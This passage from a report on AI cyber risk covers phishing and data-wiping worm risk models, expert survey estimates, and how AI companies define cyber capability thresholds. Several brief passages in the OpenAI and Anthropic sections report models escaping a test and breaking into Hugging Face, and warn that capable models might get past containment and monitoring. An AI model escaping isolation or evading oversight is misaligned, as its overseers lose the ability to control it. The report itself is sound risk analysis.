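Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing. Their sample threshold is crossed when AI changes attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or changes the threat landscape rapidly or dramatically. They divide this threshold into areas such as vulnerability discovery and social engineering (manipulating people). They then divide phishing, a form of social engineering, into measurable variables, including how credible the messages are, how skilled the attacker is, how many messages the defences catch and how fast defenders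 adapt.

The evidence they collect shows why a network needs both attackers and defenders. In a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in messages that AI had researched and written. Messages from human experts did about equally well, while the click rate for ordinary phishing messages was 12%. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. Modelling only the AI click rate would suggest a disaster, and modelling only the detection rate would suggest that phishing was nearly over. The outcome in practice depends on how many organisations use such a detector, which is a separate variable.

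Forecasts in this field also become outdated quickly. When Lohn and Jackson modelled the effects of AI on phishing in 2022, AI matched human experts, at a click rate of 30%, only under their most optimistic assumptions about AI. In the experiment two years later, AI achieved a click rate well above 30%.

Other figures are harder to turn into probabilities. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, roughly four times as many. The comparison starts before generative AI was widely used and doesn't separate the effect of AI from other causes. The number of attacks is also a poor measure of harm. The FBI received 193,407 complaints about phishing and similar deception in 2024, with reported losses of just over $70 million, or about $360 per complaint.

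Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce and that experts disagree. The network will soon be out of date unless someone keeps revising both its structure and its numbers. Its final output can't be checked directly, because no data exists on when past risks became intolerable. They instead propose indirect tests, such as whether a network given only earlier data would have predicted the extortion and espionage campaigns of 2025.

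A SaferAI model produces a dollar amount, which a regulator can compare with a dollar limit. The final variable in a Berkeley network might have states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", so someone has to decide what counts as intolerable before the network can give it a probability. Jackson and colleagues regard this as a decision for society that can't be settled with statistics. They add that the people exposed to AI-enabled attacks did not choose the risk and don't control it, and that public opinion may be slow to change what developers do.

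## A risk model for data-damaging worms

Halstead and Righetti model only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on a large number of computers. None of SaferAI's nine scenarios involves such a worm. Two of these worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread in 2017 and caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively, which may make them the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. Many people also seem willing to release a worm like this if they could. According to Halstead and Righetti, the main obstacle is one narrow task, writing the exploit.

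They were less worried about worms that only clog networks with traffic, because these usually do less lasting damage, and about worms that break physical equipment, because these are much harder to build.

### What the 2017 worms cost

The NotPetya figure comes mostly from a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues. They added up the losses of eight companies outside Ukraine, which came to $1.8 billion. They then estimated that those companies' customers lost about $7.3 billion, by comparing them with similar firms that had no link to the attack. The total of $9.1 billion may be too high, because some sales moved to competitors or to a later month. It may also be too low, because it leaves out Ukraine, where about three-quarters of the infections occurred. A cruder calculation from a Ukrainian minister's estimate gives only $2.6 billion, but Halstead and Righetti trust it less.

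There is less evidence on WannaCry's cost. Scaling up the known cost to English hospitals gives an estimate of about $1 billion. NotPetya cost about $17,000 per infected computer. At that rate, WannaCry's 230,000 infections would have cost about $4 billion, which Halstead and Righetti treat as the upper limit.

Some published figures for older worms are far higher, such as $65 billion for SoBig in 2003. Halstead and Righetti set these figures aside because the sources don't explain how they were calculated. At a single congressional hearing that year, estimates for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

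Both of the 2017 worms could have done much more damage. WannaCry contained an off switch, which a researcher found and triggered about seven hours into the attack. Russia had aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, and Microsoft had released a patch before either worm appeared. Halstead and Righetti compared several estimates of a worst case:

| Method | Estimated damage |
|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps spreading at its early rate for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
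| NotPetya costs the whole world 0.5% of GDP, as a minister said it cost Ukraine | $408 billion |
| NotPetya destroys 5% of the world's computers, as an official said it did in Ukraine | $25 billion |
| Three worm scenarios published by the insurer Lloyd's in 2019 | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The first estimate assumes that infections would have kept doubling every 1.2 hours, but a worm slows down as it runs out of victims and as defenders disconnect their systems. Damage also need not rise in proportion to infections, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to close, so losing the rest adds less damage. The third estimate counts only the price of new computers, and its published inputs (100 million computers at $500 each) actually multiply to $50 billion.

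Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worst-case worm in 2017 would have caused roughly $100 billion in damage. Since security has improved, they regard damage on that scale as the upper end of what a worm could do today, and they use $150 billion as a rough upper limit. Their chapter on damage sets the lower limit at $10 billion, but the simulations they ran with the survey answers start at $1 billion.

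### The case for a single bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti call the exploits that matter "elite exploits". They define an elite exploit as one that lets an attacker remotely run any program on someone else's computer, with at least an administrator's powers and without the victim clicking on or opening anything. It must also work against software on more than 10 million systems. A worm that doesn't depend on people clicking spreads faster and further, and an administrator's powers let it destroy backups as well as ordinary files.

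The best evidence that these exploits are the bottleneck is that worms appeared soon after some of them became public. The dataset of major worms that Halstead and Righetti use contains only two attacks between 2009 and 2023, WannaCry and NotPetya, and both came within three months of the Shadow Brokers' leak of the NSA's exploits. A third worm appeared about a month after the leak and used seven of the stolen tools, but it destroyed nothing and its developer soon withdrew it.

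Evidence on time and price supports the same conclusion. NSA analysts reportedly spent almost a year on the main exploit behind both 2017 worms, while software that locks or wipes a victim's files sells for about $1,000. Halstead and Righetti also used Claude to search Google's records of zero-days that attackers had exploited. They found about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025, though nobody outside has checked the search. None came from hobbyists or individual professionals, the two lowest classes of actor.

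Two attacks after one leak are a small sample, and the leak may not have given both states a new ability. Russia could probably write elite exploits already, but using one in a worm would have spoiled it for espionage. The leaked exploits were losing their value anyway, so Russia gave up little by using them. Halstead and Righetti point out that elite exploits would still be scarce under this explanation, even for the most capable states.

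The rest of the work takes skill too. WannaCry contained many errors, though a state's hackers wrote it. Halstead and Righetti can't tell whether it took 3 months of one person's labour or the equivalent of 25. They therefore estimated the two abilities separately, and so did the people they surveyed. The table gives the median probability that a randomly chosen member of each class could do the work within a year:

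| Class | Elite exploit: authors | Experts | Superforecasters | Rest of the worm: authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| TA2 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% | 8% | 0% | 7% |
| TA3 | 6% | 1% | 25% | 33% | 5% | 50% |
| TA4 | 33% | 27% | 70% | 100% | 55% | 95% |
| TA5 | 95% | 94% | 95% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

All three groups consider the exploit harder than the rest for the middle classes of attacker, where the comparison matters most. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Halstead and Righetti moved their own exploit estimates for TA3 and TA4 towards the survey answers.

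The experts' near-zero figure for TA2 in the right half of the table is also a problem, because an AI model that gives individual professionals only the exploit changes little if they can't build the rest of a worm. Halstead and Righetti reply that an AI model good enough to write elite exploits would probably be good at the other programming too. That is plausible, but it means the dangerous capability is broader than exploit writing.

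### From attackers to expected damage

The formula starts with the five classes of threat actor. For each class, capability is the probability that a randomly chosen member could launch a data-damaging worm within a year. Multiplying it by willingness, the chance that at least one member would do so if able, gives the class's yearly chance of attacking:

pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

The chance that a class does not attack is 1 − pᵢ. Multiplying these chances for all five classes gives the chance that nobody attacks, and the remainder is the chance that somebody does:

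chance of any attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Simply adding the five values of p would count a year in which two classes attack twice. The last steps bring in the damage and the baseline:

expected damage = chance of any attack × damage per attack

added damage = expected damage with the new AI capability − expected damage without it

In Halstead and Righetti's example, an attack that is 20% likely in a given year and would cause $10 billion in damage has an expected damage of 0.2 × $10 billion = $2 billion. If the attack were 5% likely without AI, the expected damage would be $0.5 billion, so AI would add $1.5 billion.

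The formula covers only the first major worm of the year. A first attack might frighten companies into improving their security, or it might inspire imitators, and Halstead and Righetti found these effects too hard to model.

In the median estimates, nearly all the baseline risk, meaning the risk without further progress in AI, comes from states. For TA4, the class that includes North Korea, capability is 33% and willingness 4%, so p is about 1.3%. For TA5, the most capable states, capability is 95% and willingness 3%, so p is about 2.9%. Together these two classes give a chance of about 4% a year, and the other three add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

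History suggests a higher chance, about 13% a year, because two worms each did at least $1 billion in damage between 2009 and 2025. But both relied on the same leak, so they may be the result of a single unlucky event. The formula doesn't account for such a link because it treats the classes as independent.

### The trigger and the survey

To estimate what AI would add, Halstead and Righetti imagined a study at the end of 2025 which finds that frontier AI enables 25% of TA2 actors (moderately skilled lone hackers) to find vulnerabilities and write elite exploits within three months of full-time work. They call this result "Elite Exploit Uplift". By default, they also assumed that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards.

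This trigger is more useful to a risk modeller than a benchmark score because it specifies who succeeds, at what task and how quickly. It is also much slower and more expensive to test, because evaluators have to recruit the hackers and wait three months.

Halstead and Righetti then ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents, of whom 13 were superforecasters and 8 were experts in cybersecurity or AI's effects on it. The number fell to 17 in the second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, because only 4 experts responded. Respondents read a 16-page version of the analysis that left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates to avoid influencing the answers.

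Respondents in the first wave estimated the overall risk directly, as well as each part of the formula. The two methods might give different answers if the formula left out something important. Respondents in the second wave estimated only capability and willingness, over 12 months instead of three. They could also take account of Anthropic's report on the Chinese espionage campaign.

With so few experts, one person's answer can change the median a lot. Halstead and Righetti recruited whichever experts were easy to reach, and some of them had commented on drafts of the analysis. The experts did not discuss their reasoning with one another, and nobody can check how accurate most of their answers are, because they concern a hypothetical study.

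### A threefold rise in risk

Applying the formula to the estimates implies that Elite Exploit Uplift would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. Each group's uncertainty range spans a factor of 10 to 100. The estimates of the experts, superforecasters and authors usually differ by less than a factor of 10, but the groups disagree about which attackers would cause the extra damage.

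Respondents also directly estimated the chance that at least one worm would do $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. With the uplift, the median expert put the chance at 41%, about 3.5 times the baseline. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, three times the baseline. The two groups closely agreed on how much AI would multiply the risk, although the experts' estimate with the uplift was nearly three times as high as the superforecasters'.

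Respondents attributed the increase mainly to the large number of lone hackers and their lack of restraint compared with states. Some added that less skilled attackers were more likely to cause massive damage by accident, and that an AI model able to help lone hackers would probably strengthen the higher classes too.

Estimates of the total damage from all data-damaging worms in 2026 were much larger:

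| | Without further AI progress | With Elite Exploit Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Median superforecaster | $10 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti find the baselines in this table implausibly high. The historical record suggests about $1 billion in damage a year, and since a few huge attacks probably do most of the damage, smaller worms are unlikely to account for the gap. The higher figures start from the same baselines, so they are doubtful too. The ratio between the columns is better evidence, because a respondent who overestimates the damage in both cases by the same factor still gets the ratio right.

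### Safeguards and early access for defenders

The first wave also compared the default, an AI model that anyone can download and use without restrictions, with two other policies. Under one, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse requests for exploits, and works to stop users from getting around the refusals. Under the other, the public at first gets only this restricted version, while four large software companies and three groups of vetted security testers get an unrestricted one. After four months, anyone can download the unrestricted version.

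The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought either policy would reduce the chance of a $10 billion worm. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected very little effect. Many worried that sophisticated attackers would steal the model, remove its safeguards and sell elite exploits as a service. Others noted that a developer who can watch how people use a model may spot suspicious patterns, but will struggle to tell criminals from legitimate researchers.

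The main objection to early access was that four months might be too short. Defenders have many systems to protect and may find more flaws than they can quickly fix. Some respondents also thought that releasing the model to everyone afterwards would undo much of the benefit. Anthropic did not plan such a release when it gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos, so the survey's doubts only partly apply to its approach.

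The first policy, a single company's refusals, would probably prevent less harm than the survey suggests. Halstead and Righetti told respondents to assume that no downloadable model was meaningfully better than the best one of August 2024, so attackers in the survey's scenario had no good alternative to the restricted model. By 2026, real attackers had much better alternatives.

### Where the formula falls short

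The formula has no separate term for the number of actors, and Halstead and Righetti write that in retrospect it might have been better to include one. Willingness already depends on the size of the class, but capability describes a single member. Multiplying the two works if exactly one member is willing. But if ten lone hackers are willing, and each has an independent 25% chance of being able to build a worm, the chance that at least one can is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The formula can never give more than 25% in this case.

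Halstead and Righetti avoid this problem by assuming equal capability within a class, so either all the members can build a worm or none can. This simplification is tolerable for five powerful states. It fits badly with a trigger based on a quarter of a class of 10,000 to 100,000 people gaining the ability, and it could make the formula understate the risk from those people.

Leaving out the benefits to defenders raises the estimate instead. The formula assumes that AI helps only the attacker, although the same AI model could find flaws for a software company to fix. Halstead and Righetti expect the danger to be greatest in the first weeks or months after a release, while users are still installing patches, and think the longer-term balance between attack and defence is unclear. Respondents who estimated the overall risk directly could allow for better defences and still expected it to triple,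 which is some evidence that the omission doesn't account for the whole increase.

The model also covers only worms that don't change after their release. Expert reviewers suggested other kinds that might do comparable damage without an elite exploit, including worms that combine many weaker exploits and worms that use AI to change as they spread. According to Scientific American, researchers have built a prototype AI-powered worm that doesn't rely on a single weakness, in an isolated virtual environment where it can't infect real computers. If attackers could make such worms work outside the laboratory, a company that tested only for elite exploits might miss the danger. Halstead and Righetti accept that these worms may require other capability thresholds, which AI models may reach sooner.

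### How much risk is too much

Halstead and Righetti do not say whether an extra $1 billion to $10 billion a year is too much, because they think a risk model can't determine what risk is acceptable. They conclude only that there is an initial case for AI companies to test for this ability and to consider safeguards if it appears.

The choice can't come from the worm model, because two people could accept every number in it and still disagree about whether it describes a severe risk. Published thresholds for severe harm differ widely. NotPetya did about ten times the $1 billion in damage set in California's law, but even a worm at the $150 billion upper limit might fall short of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions".

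The added damage is also a yearly average, so, like SaferAI's totals, it is hard to compare with a limit on single disasters. An extra $2 billion a year could mean a 20% chance each year of a $10 billion worm or a 2% chance of a $100 billion one.

### Forecasts that AI overtook

Participants in the first wave also forecast when AI would reach the trigger. According to the summary of Halstead and Righetti's report, the median superforecaster said 2029 and the median expert said 2031. A later chapter of the report gives 2030 and 2032.

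Progress in 2026 was much faster than those dates suggest. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws in Firefox, the model succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos, which the company previewed in April, produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. Another Mythos exploit had every property of an elite exploit except reach, because the software it attacked runs on far fewer than 10 million systems.

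These results come close to the trigger but do not meet it. Anthropic's specialists obtained them with very large computing budgets, whereas the trigger concerns what a moderately skilled person could do alone in three months. Halstead and Righetti also considered the trigger unmet because the public could not access Mythos without strong safeguards. But they could not rule out that a downloadable version without safeguards would meet it, and they now call the survey's dates conservative.

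The wrong dates do not discredit the damage estimates, because respondents assumed the capability already existed when estimating damage. But the errors make the default assumption of unrestricted access more important. Halstead and Righetti estimate that downloadable models are about six months behind the frontier. They advise companies that set capability thresholds to count expected harm over only the first 6 to 12 months, because after that attackers can switch to a comparable model without safeguards.

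## Where AI companies set their capability thresholds

Most AI companies define their cyber thresholds in a sentence or two about what a model could do or help someone do, which is looser than Halstead and Righetti's trigger for worms. Each definition still implies a risk model, a view of how AI would lead to severe harm. AI might help novices, help experts, make attacks cheaper or more numerous, or carry out whole attacks without people.

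OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have updated or restated their policies since April 2026. The definitions below for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and the coding start-up Magic are as Jackson and colleagues quoted them in January 2026. Companies revise these documents often, so some wording may have changed since.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from scaling up. It could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI's main worry at this level is that a surge in existing kinds of attack could give attackers an advantage over defenders.

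OpenAI also warns that a High model able to work for long periods without direction might get past the isolation and monitoring used to contain it, and that the company could then lose track of other risks too. OpenAI published this warning in April 2025, more than a year before its models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" if, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and write working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish. The implied risk model is that complete automation would let one person cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. OpenAI considers novel attacks the most serious because they are unpredictable. In its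 summary, High capability amplifies existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open new ones.

The two levels also require different responses. For a High model, OpenAI must have strong security during development, safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company, and safeguards against misuse before releasing it. For a Critical model, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate, which it had not done as of April 2025.

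OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in its Astra model. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, but let other work continue. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concluded that the company needs an approach that goes beyond its current framework. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework for its new practices in late September. OpenAI has not changed its definitions of High and Critical during this period.

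*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, called the High threshold vague and objected to its emphasis on automation, because AI could help human attackers enormously before it automates their work. It also called the Critical threshold extremely high. But it argued that cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes if a company keeps the model on its own servers, since people would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the company could withdraw the model. That argument is weaker for a fast worm, which could do its damage before the company withdrew the model.

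OpenAI later explained that a model is High if it can either write working zero-day exploits that operate remotely against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" complex and stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. This partly answers the objection about automation, because meaningful assistance does not require it. But the ability to write such zero-day exploits is close to Critical, which differs mainly in requiring them for "many" systems, at all levels of severity, and without human help. The boundary between High and Critical therefore depends partly on how many systems count as "many."

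OpenAI's separate framework for legal compliance has three cyber tiers. At Tier 1, a model gives no more help than public resources do, or gives material help with known methods. Tier 2 closely follows the High threshold in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI adds that the uplift goes to "small organizations", while the High threshold names no particular attacker. Tier 3 is nearly identical to the Critical threshold.

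### Google DeepMind's single level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has one cyber threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1", which is unchanged from version 3.0. A model reaches it by providing enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale. The definition does not specify an attacker, attack stage or target, or require automation. Helping novices, helping experts and increasing the number of attacks could all count, provided the attacks are high-impact and the added harm is severe.

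This breadth makes the threshold less likely to become outdated, but outsiders can learn little from it about what the company tests for. Google DeepMind says it identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then works out the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow them, though its published cyber threshold does not list those abilities.

Version 3.1, published in April 2026, also introduced "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but less than severe. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a company announcement updated that month, explains that Google DeepMind added them only "in certain domains". One domain covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers a model's ability to understand its situation and evade oversight. Cyberattacks have no tracked capability level, though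 Google DeepMind may add more in future.

The omission matters because Google DeepMind treats a model that reaches none of its levels as posing an acceptable risk. The framework now applies extra scrutiny to models that could contribute to significant but not severe harm in biology. It has no equivalent step for cybersecurity, although the company says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. A tracked level for cyber would also require distinguishing significant harm from severe harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomes the tracked levels but notes that the framework does not explain how the two differ in practice.

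When a model reaches the cyber threshold, Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases the model to the public. It also recommends "Security Level 2+" for the model's weights, which is one of RAND's security levels with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. States might want to steal such a model, but Google DeepMind judges that the benefit of stricter security probably does not justify slowing innovation, because automated defences and social adaptation would limit the harm from a theft. SaferAI's estimates assume that defenders do not change, and the case for the lower security level would be much weaker under that assumption.

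### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Magic

Microsoft defines its thresholds largely by the attacker's skill. At its High level, a model gives people of low to medium skill "meaningful uplift" with highly disruptive or destructive attacks. At Critical, it helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or enables well-resourced experts to carry out new and effective strategies against hardened targets. A model useful only to experts could therefore reach Critical without reaching High.

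A model reaches Amazon's threshold if it helps someone with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. The help must go beyond what publicly available research and tools offer.

Meta starts from harmful outcomes and works back to the abilities that would make them possible. It lists three outcomes: a fully automated break-in at a large company with excellent security, the discovery and exploitation of zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them, and widespread economic damage from automated scams. Meta compares the AI's costs with black-market prices. For zero-days, it also specifies flaws that would take a team of human experts at least a month to find.

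The link between an outcome and the ability named for it is not always strong. For the automated break-in, Meta names the ability to solve complex hacking-competition puzzles at a professional's level. A model could do that and still get lost in a large network or set off an alarm there.

Magic's definition, which contains the most numbers, covers a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. It also covers access to a major government's classified information, and a talented computer science student having a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure with three months and $1 million of computing. That budget is the upper limit for an OC3 operation on RAND's scale, so the student is far better equipped than RAND's hobbyist.

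The table compares the thresholds. The last column is an interpretation, since the companies do not use these categories themselves.

| Company and level | Attacker | What the AI model does | Target | Implied risk model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not specified | Removes bottlenecks, for example by automating attacks or exploits | Reasonably hardened targets, for whole attacks | More numerous attacks |
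| OpenAI, Critical | Anyone, with little or no involvement | Exploits zero-days or carries out novel attacks by itself | Hardened systems | Complete automation |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Not specified | Helps enough to add severe expected harm | Not specified | Any route to severe harm |
| Microsoft, High | Low to medium skill | Helps with disruptive or destructive attacks | Includes critical infrastructure | Help for novices |
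| Microsoft, Critical | Low skill, or well-resourced experts | Helps novices exploit major flaws, or experts use new strategies | Hardened targets, for experts | Help for novices or experts |
| Amazon, Critical | Moderate skill | Helps find new vulnerabilities and automates exploitation | Not specified | Help for less skilled attackers |
| Meta, break-ins | Not specified | Automates a whole attack | A well-protected company | Complete automation |
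| Meta, zero-days | Not specified | Automates discovery and exploitation | Popular, well-secured software | Cheaper attacks |
| Meta, scams | Not specified | Automates long-running fraud | Individuals and companies | Cheaper and more numerous crimes |
| Magic, Critical | Experts, or a talented student | Cuts experts' costs tenfold, or gives the student a substantial chance of success | Includes critical infrastructure | Cheaper attacks and help for novices |

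The companies also differ in how much of an attack their thresholds cover. Amazon's covers only finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which in effect assumes that these are the bottleneck. Meta's threshold for break-ins covers the entire attack. A model could reach OpenAI's High level either by producing excellent exploits, even if it could do little else, or by carrying out ordinary attacks from start to finish.

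Jackson and colleagues find some convergence among companies. They list five that treat the development of exploits or zero-days as an important sign of danger, though only OpenAI and Meta refer to complete automation of the attack. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum and METR as evidence of a broad consensus that frontier models can accelerate cyber threats, but the companies have not agreed on how much acceleration is too much.

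Some developers had no cyber threshold in January 2026. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk without specifying a threshold, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no safety framework.

### How one model could get two verdicts

Suppose an AI model can guide a beginner through a destructive attack on a hospital, but the beginner has to carry out every step. The model would reach Microsoft's High level if the company judged the help "meaningful". It would not cross any of Meta's thresholds, because all three of Meta's scenarios require automation.

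A model could also match Meta's scenario for scams without reaching either of Microsoft's levels, which concern disruptive attacks, vulnerabilities and hardened targets. For example, it might be able to run investment scams from the first friendly message to the final transfer of money, far more cheaply than criminals can buy the same service, but be useless for breaking into computers.

Companies use the same labels for different thresholds, which makes comparison harder. A model that helps a low-skilled person exploit major vulnerabilities could be Critical by Microsoft's definition but fall well short of OpenAI's Critical level if a person still had to direct the work. A regulator therefore needs the company's definition to interpret an announcement that a model has reached "Critical". This difference does not mean that Microsoft is more cautious than OpenAI, since the safeguards a company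 requires at each level matter as much as where it sets its thresholds.

### Why Anthropic has no cyber threshold

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four capability thresholds, none of which concerns cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns the automation of research.

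The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, as quoted by Jackson and colleagues, described a dangerous cyber capability as one that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, including by finding new chains of zero-day exploits. Jackson and colleagues list no risk level for it. Anthropic removed the references to cyber operations when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

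The current policy gives general reasons for its narrow scope but none specific to cyber. Anthropic does not intend the policy to be comprehensive and wants it to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. It defines catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A cyberattack that cost $1 billion would exceed California's threshold but fall far short of that definition. An attack that disabled power or banking across several countries might come much closer to meeting it, so the definition alone doesn't explain why Anthropic left cyber out.

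Anthropic deals with legal requirements in other documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Jackson and colleagues, this framework contains risk tiers for cyber offence but does not explicitly link them to thresholds. They report that it treats an attack's novelty, persistence and extent of automation as relevant. Persistence and automation would help distinguish an AI agent that works inside a network for weeks from one that only writes an exploit.

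Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 follows the Responsible Scaling Policy's four categories. It has no chapter on offensive cyber and no rating for it, including for how likely criminals are to cause severe harm by using Claude for cyberattacks. Cyber abilities still account for much of what changed in the report. The rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low", and hacking skill matters to that risk because a model that can break into systems is harder to contain.

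Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to cover the four categories "at a minimum", so Anthropic could add another. Each report must also explain how Anthropic chose which catastrophic risks to assess.

A company can respond sensibly to a danger for which it has set no threshold. Anthropic limited access to Mythos because of its hacking abilities, although no capability threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy required this. Without a threshold, however, outsiders have no prior commitment to hold the company to. That would matter most if a competitor released a similar model and Anthropic came under pressure to relax its restrictions.

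### Novel attacks and ordinary crime

Jackson and colleagues make five criticisms of the industry's thresholds, one of which is that companies concentrate too much on new capabilities and threats. Their example is the scenario in Meta's threshold, an automated break-in at a fully patched company, which they described in January as unlikely at present. They worry that companies preparing for such events will overlook gradual improvements in ordinary methods, which could change the balance between attack and defence sooner.

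Their judgement of what was unlikely was soon out of date. By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The concern about ordinary methods is still reasonable. GovAI's report makes a similar point about cybercrime, where damage could increase by 20% without any new kind of attack.

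OpenAI considers novelty because it wants to track the risks that frontier AI creates. It closely tracks a risk only if the harmful outcome would be impossible with tools like those available in 2021 and no frontier AI. However, an outcome also counts as new if it was previously impossible at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker. A huge increase in ordinary attacks can therefore qualify, and the High threshold is mainly about such an increase. The criticism fits Amazon's threshold better, because Amazon requires the discovery of new vulnerabilities.

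In another defence, Flynn and colleagues write that Google DeepMind sharpened its thresholds to identify the threats that need the strictest governance, and that it applies other safeguards before a model reaches those thresholds. A company with thresholds only for extreme threats may still take ordinary crime seriously, but outsiders can't tell from the thresholds whether it does.

Jackson and colleagues propose breaking each threshold into elements, such as the attacker's skill or the degree of automation, and monitoring these together across several scenarios. A company would then notice if a model fell short of complete automation but had become much more useful to novices.

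### Cut-offs and vague words

The Berkeley researchers also object to yes-or-no cut-offs. If a company treats models as risky above a certain level of ability and safe below it, a small difference in ability can lead to a large difference in safeguards. The cut-off also doesn't show how likely harm is on either side.

A company eventually has to decide whether to release a model, so it needs some cut-off, even if it uses Berkeley's Bayesian network, which gives a probability instead of a yes or no. The argument for basing the cut-off on capability comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which holds that nobody can estimate future risk reliably, whereas companies can at least test what a model does.

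Anthropic's experience supports part of this view. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the ones that might be dangerous, so that it would not cross a threshold unexpectedly. Anthropic later found that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence and had to rely on observation and rough forecasts. In October 2024 it replaced the sixfold figure with more general requirements.

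Some companies make the cut-off less sharp. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" to warn it that a model may reach the actual threshold before the next full assessment. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later get more out of it. In its compliance framework, OpenAI also says that it estimates the severity and probability of cyber harm, but it gives no figures there. These practices make a company more likely to act early, but the public cannot learn from them how much risk the company accepts.

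Jackson and colleagues argue that companies can interpret words such as "meaningful", "material", "significant" and "reasonably" as they like, and that the interpretation may shift as models improve. A 30% saving in an attacker's time might seem meaningful one year and normal the next.

OpenAI's 2023 beta framework proposed a more exact threshold. A model would cross it by more than doubling the productivity of people who carry out cyber operations, measured as time saved on important tasks. The 2025 version no longer includes this measure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

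A twofold gain is easy to understand but would have been difficult to apply. Evaluators would have had to time skilled operators with and without each new model and decide which tasks were important. The choice of tasks matters because the effect depends on how much of an attacker's time they take, as in NIST's example of automation. If the tasks take half of that time and AI lets attackers do them twice as fast, the same people could carry out about a third more attacks, not twice as many.

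Anthropic has had similar trouble defining a numerical threshold outside cybersecurity. Its threshold for automated research refers to a doubling in the rate of AI progress. Readers pointed out that the original wording could mean either twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers, so Anthropic clarified it in April 2026. In July it revised the threshold again to exclude cases where overall progress stays constant but would have slowed without AI, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

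Anthropic argues that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or turn out stricter than necessary. It prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe and let the developer decide how to make that argument. Google DeepMind writes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis because the science is still developing. OpenAI says it decides whether a model has reached a threshold through a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to use several evaluations together.

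These reasons justify using judgement to weigh evidence, but not leaving the threshold undefined. A company could keep the word "meaningful" and publish an example of help that just qualifies and one of help that just falls short. Magic's definition, which describes a student, is a step in this direction because it specifies a skill level, a period, a budget and a target, although "substantial chance" remains open to interpretation. Anthropic acknowledges that organisations may have very different ideas of a good argument, and thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

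### Baselines and scope

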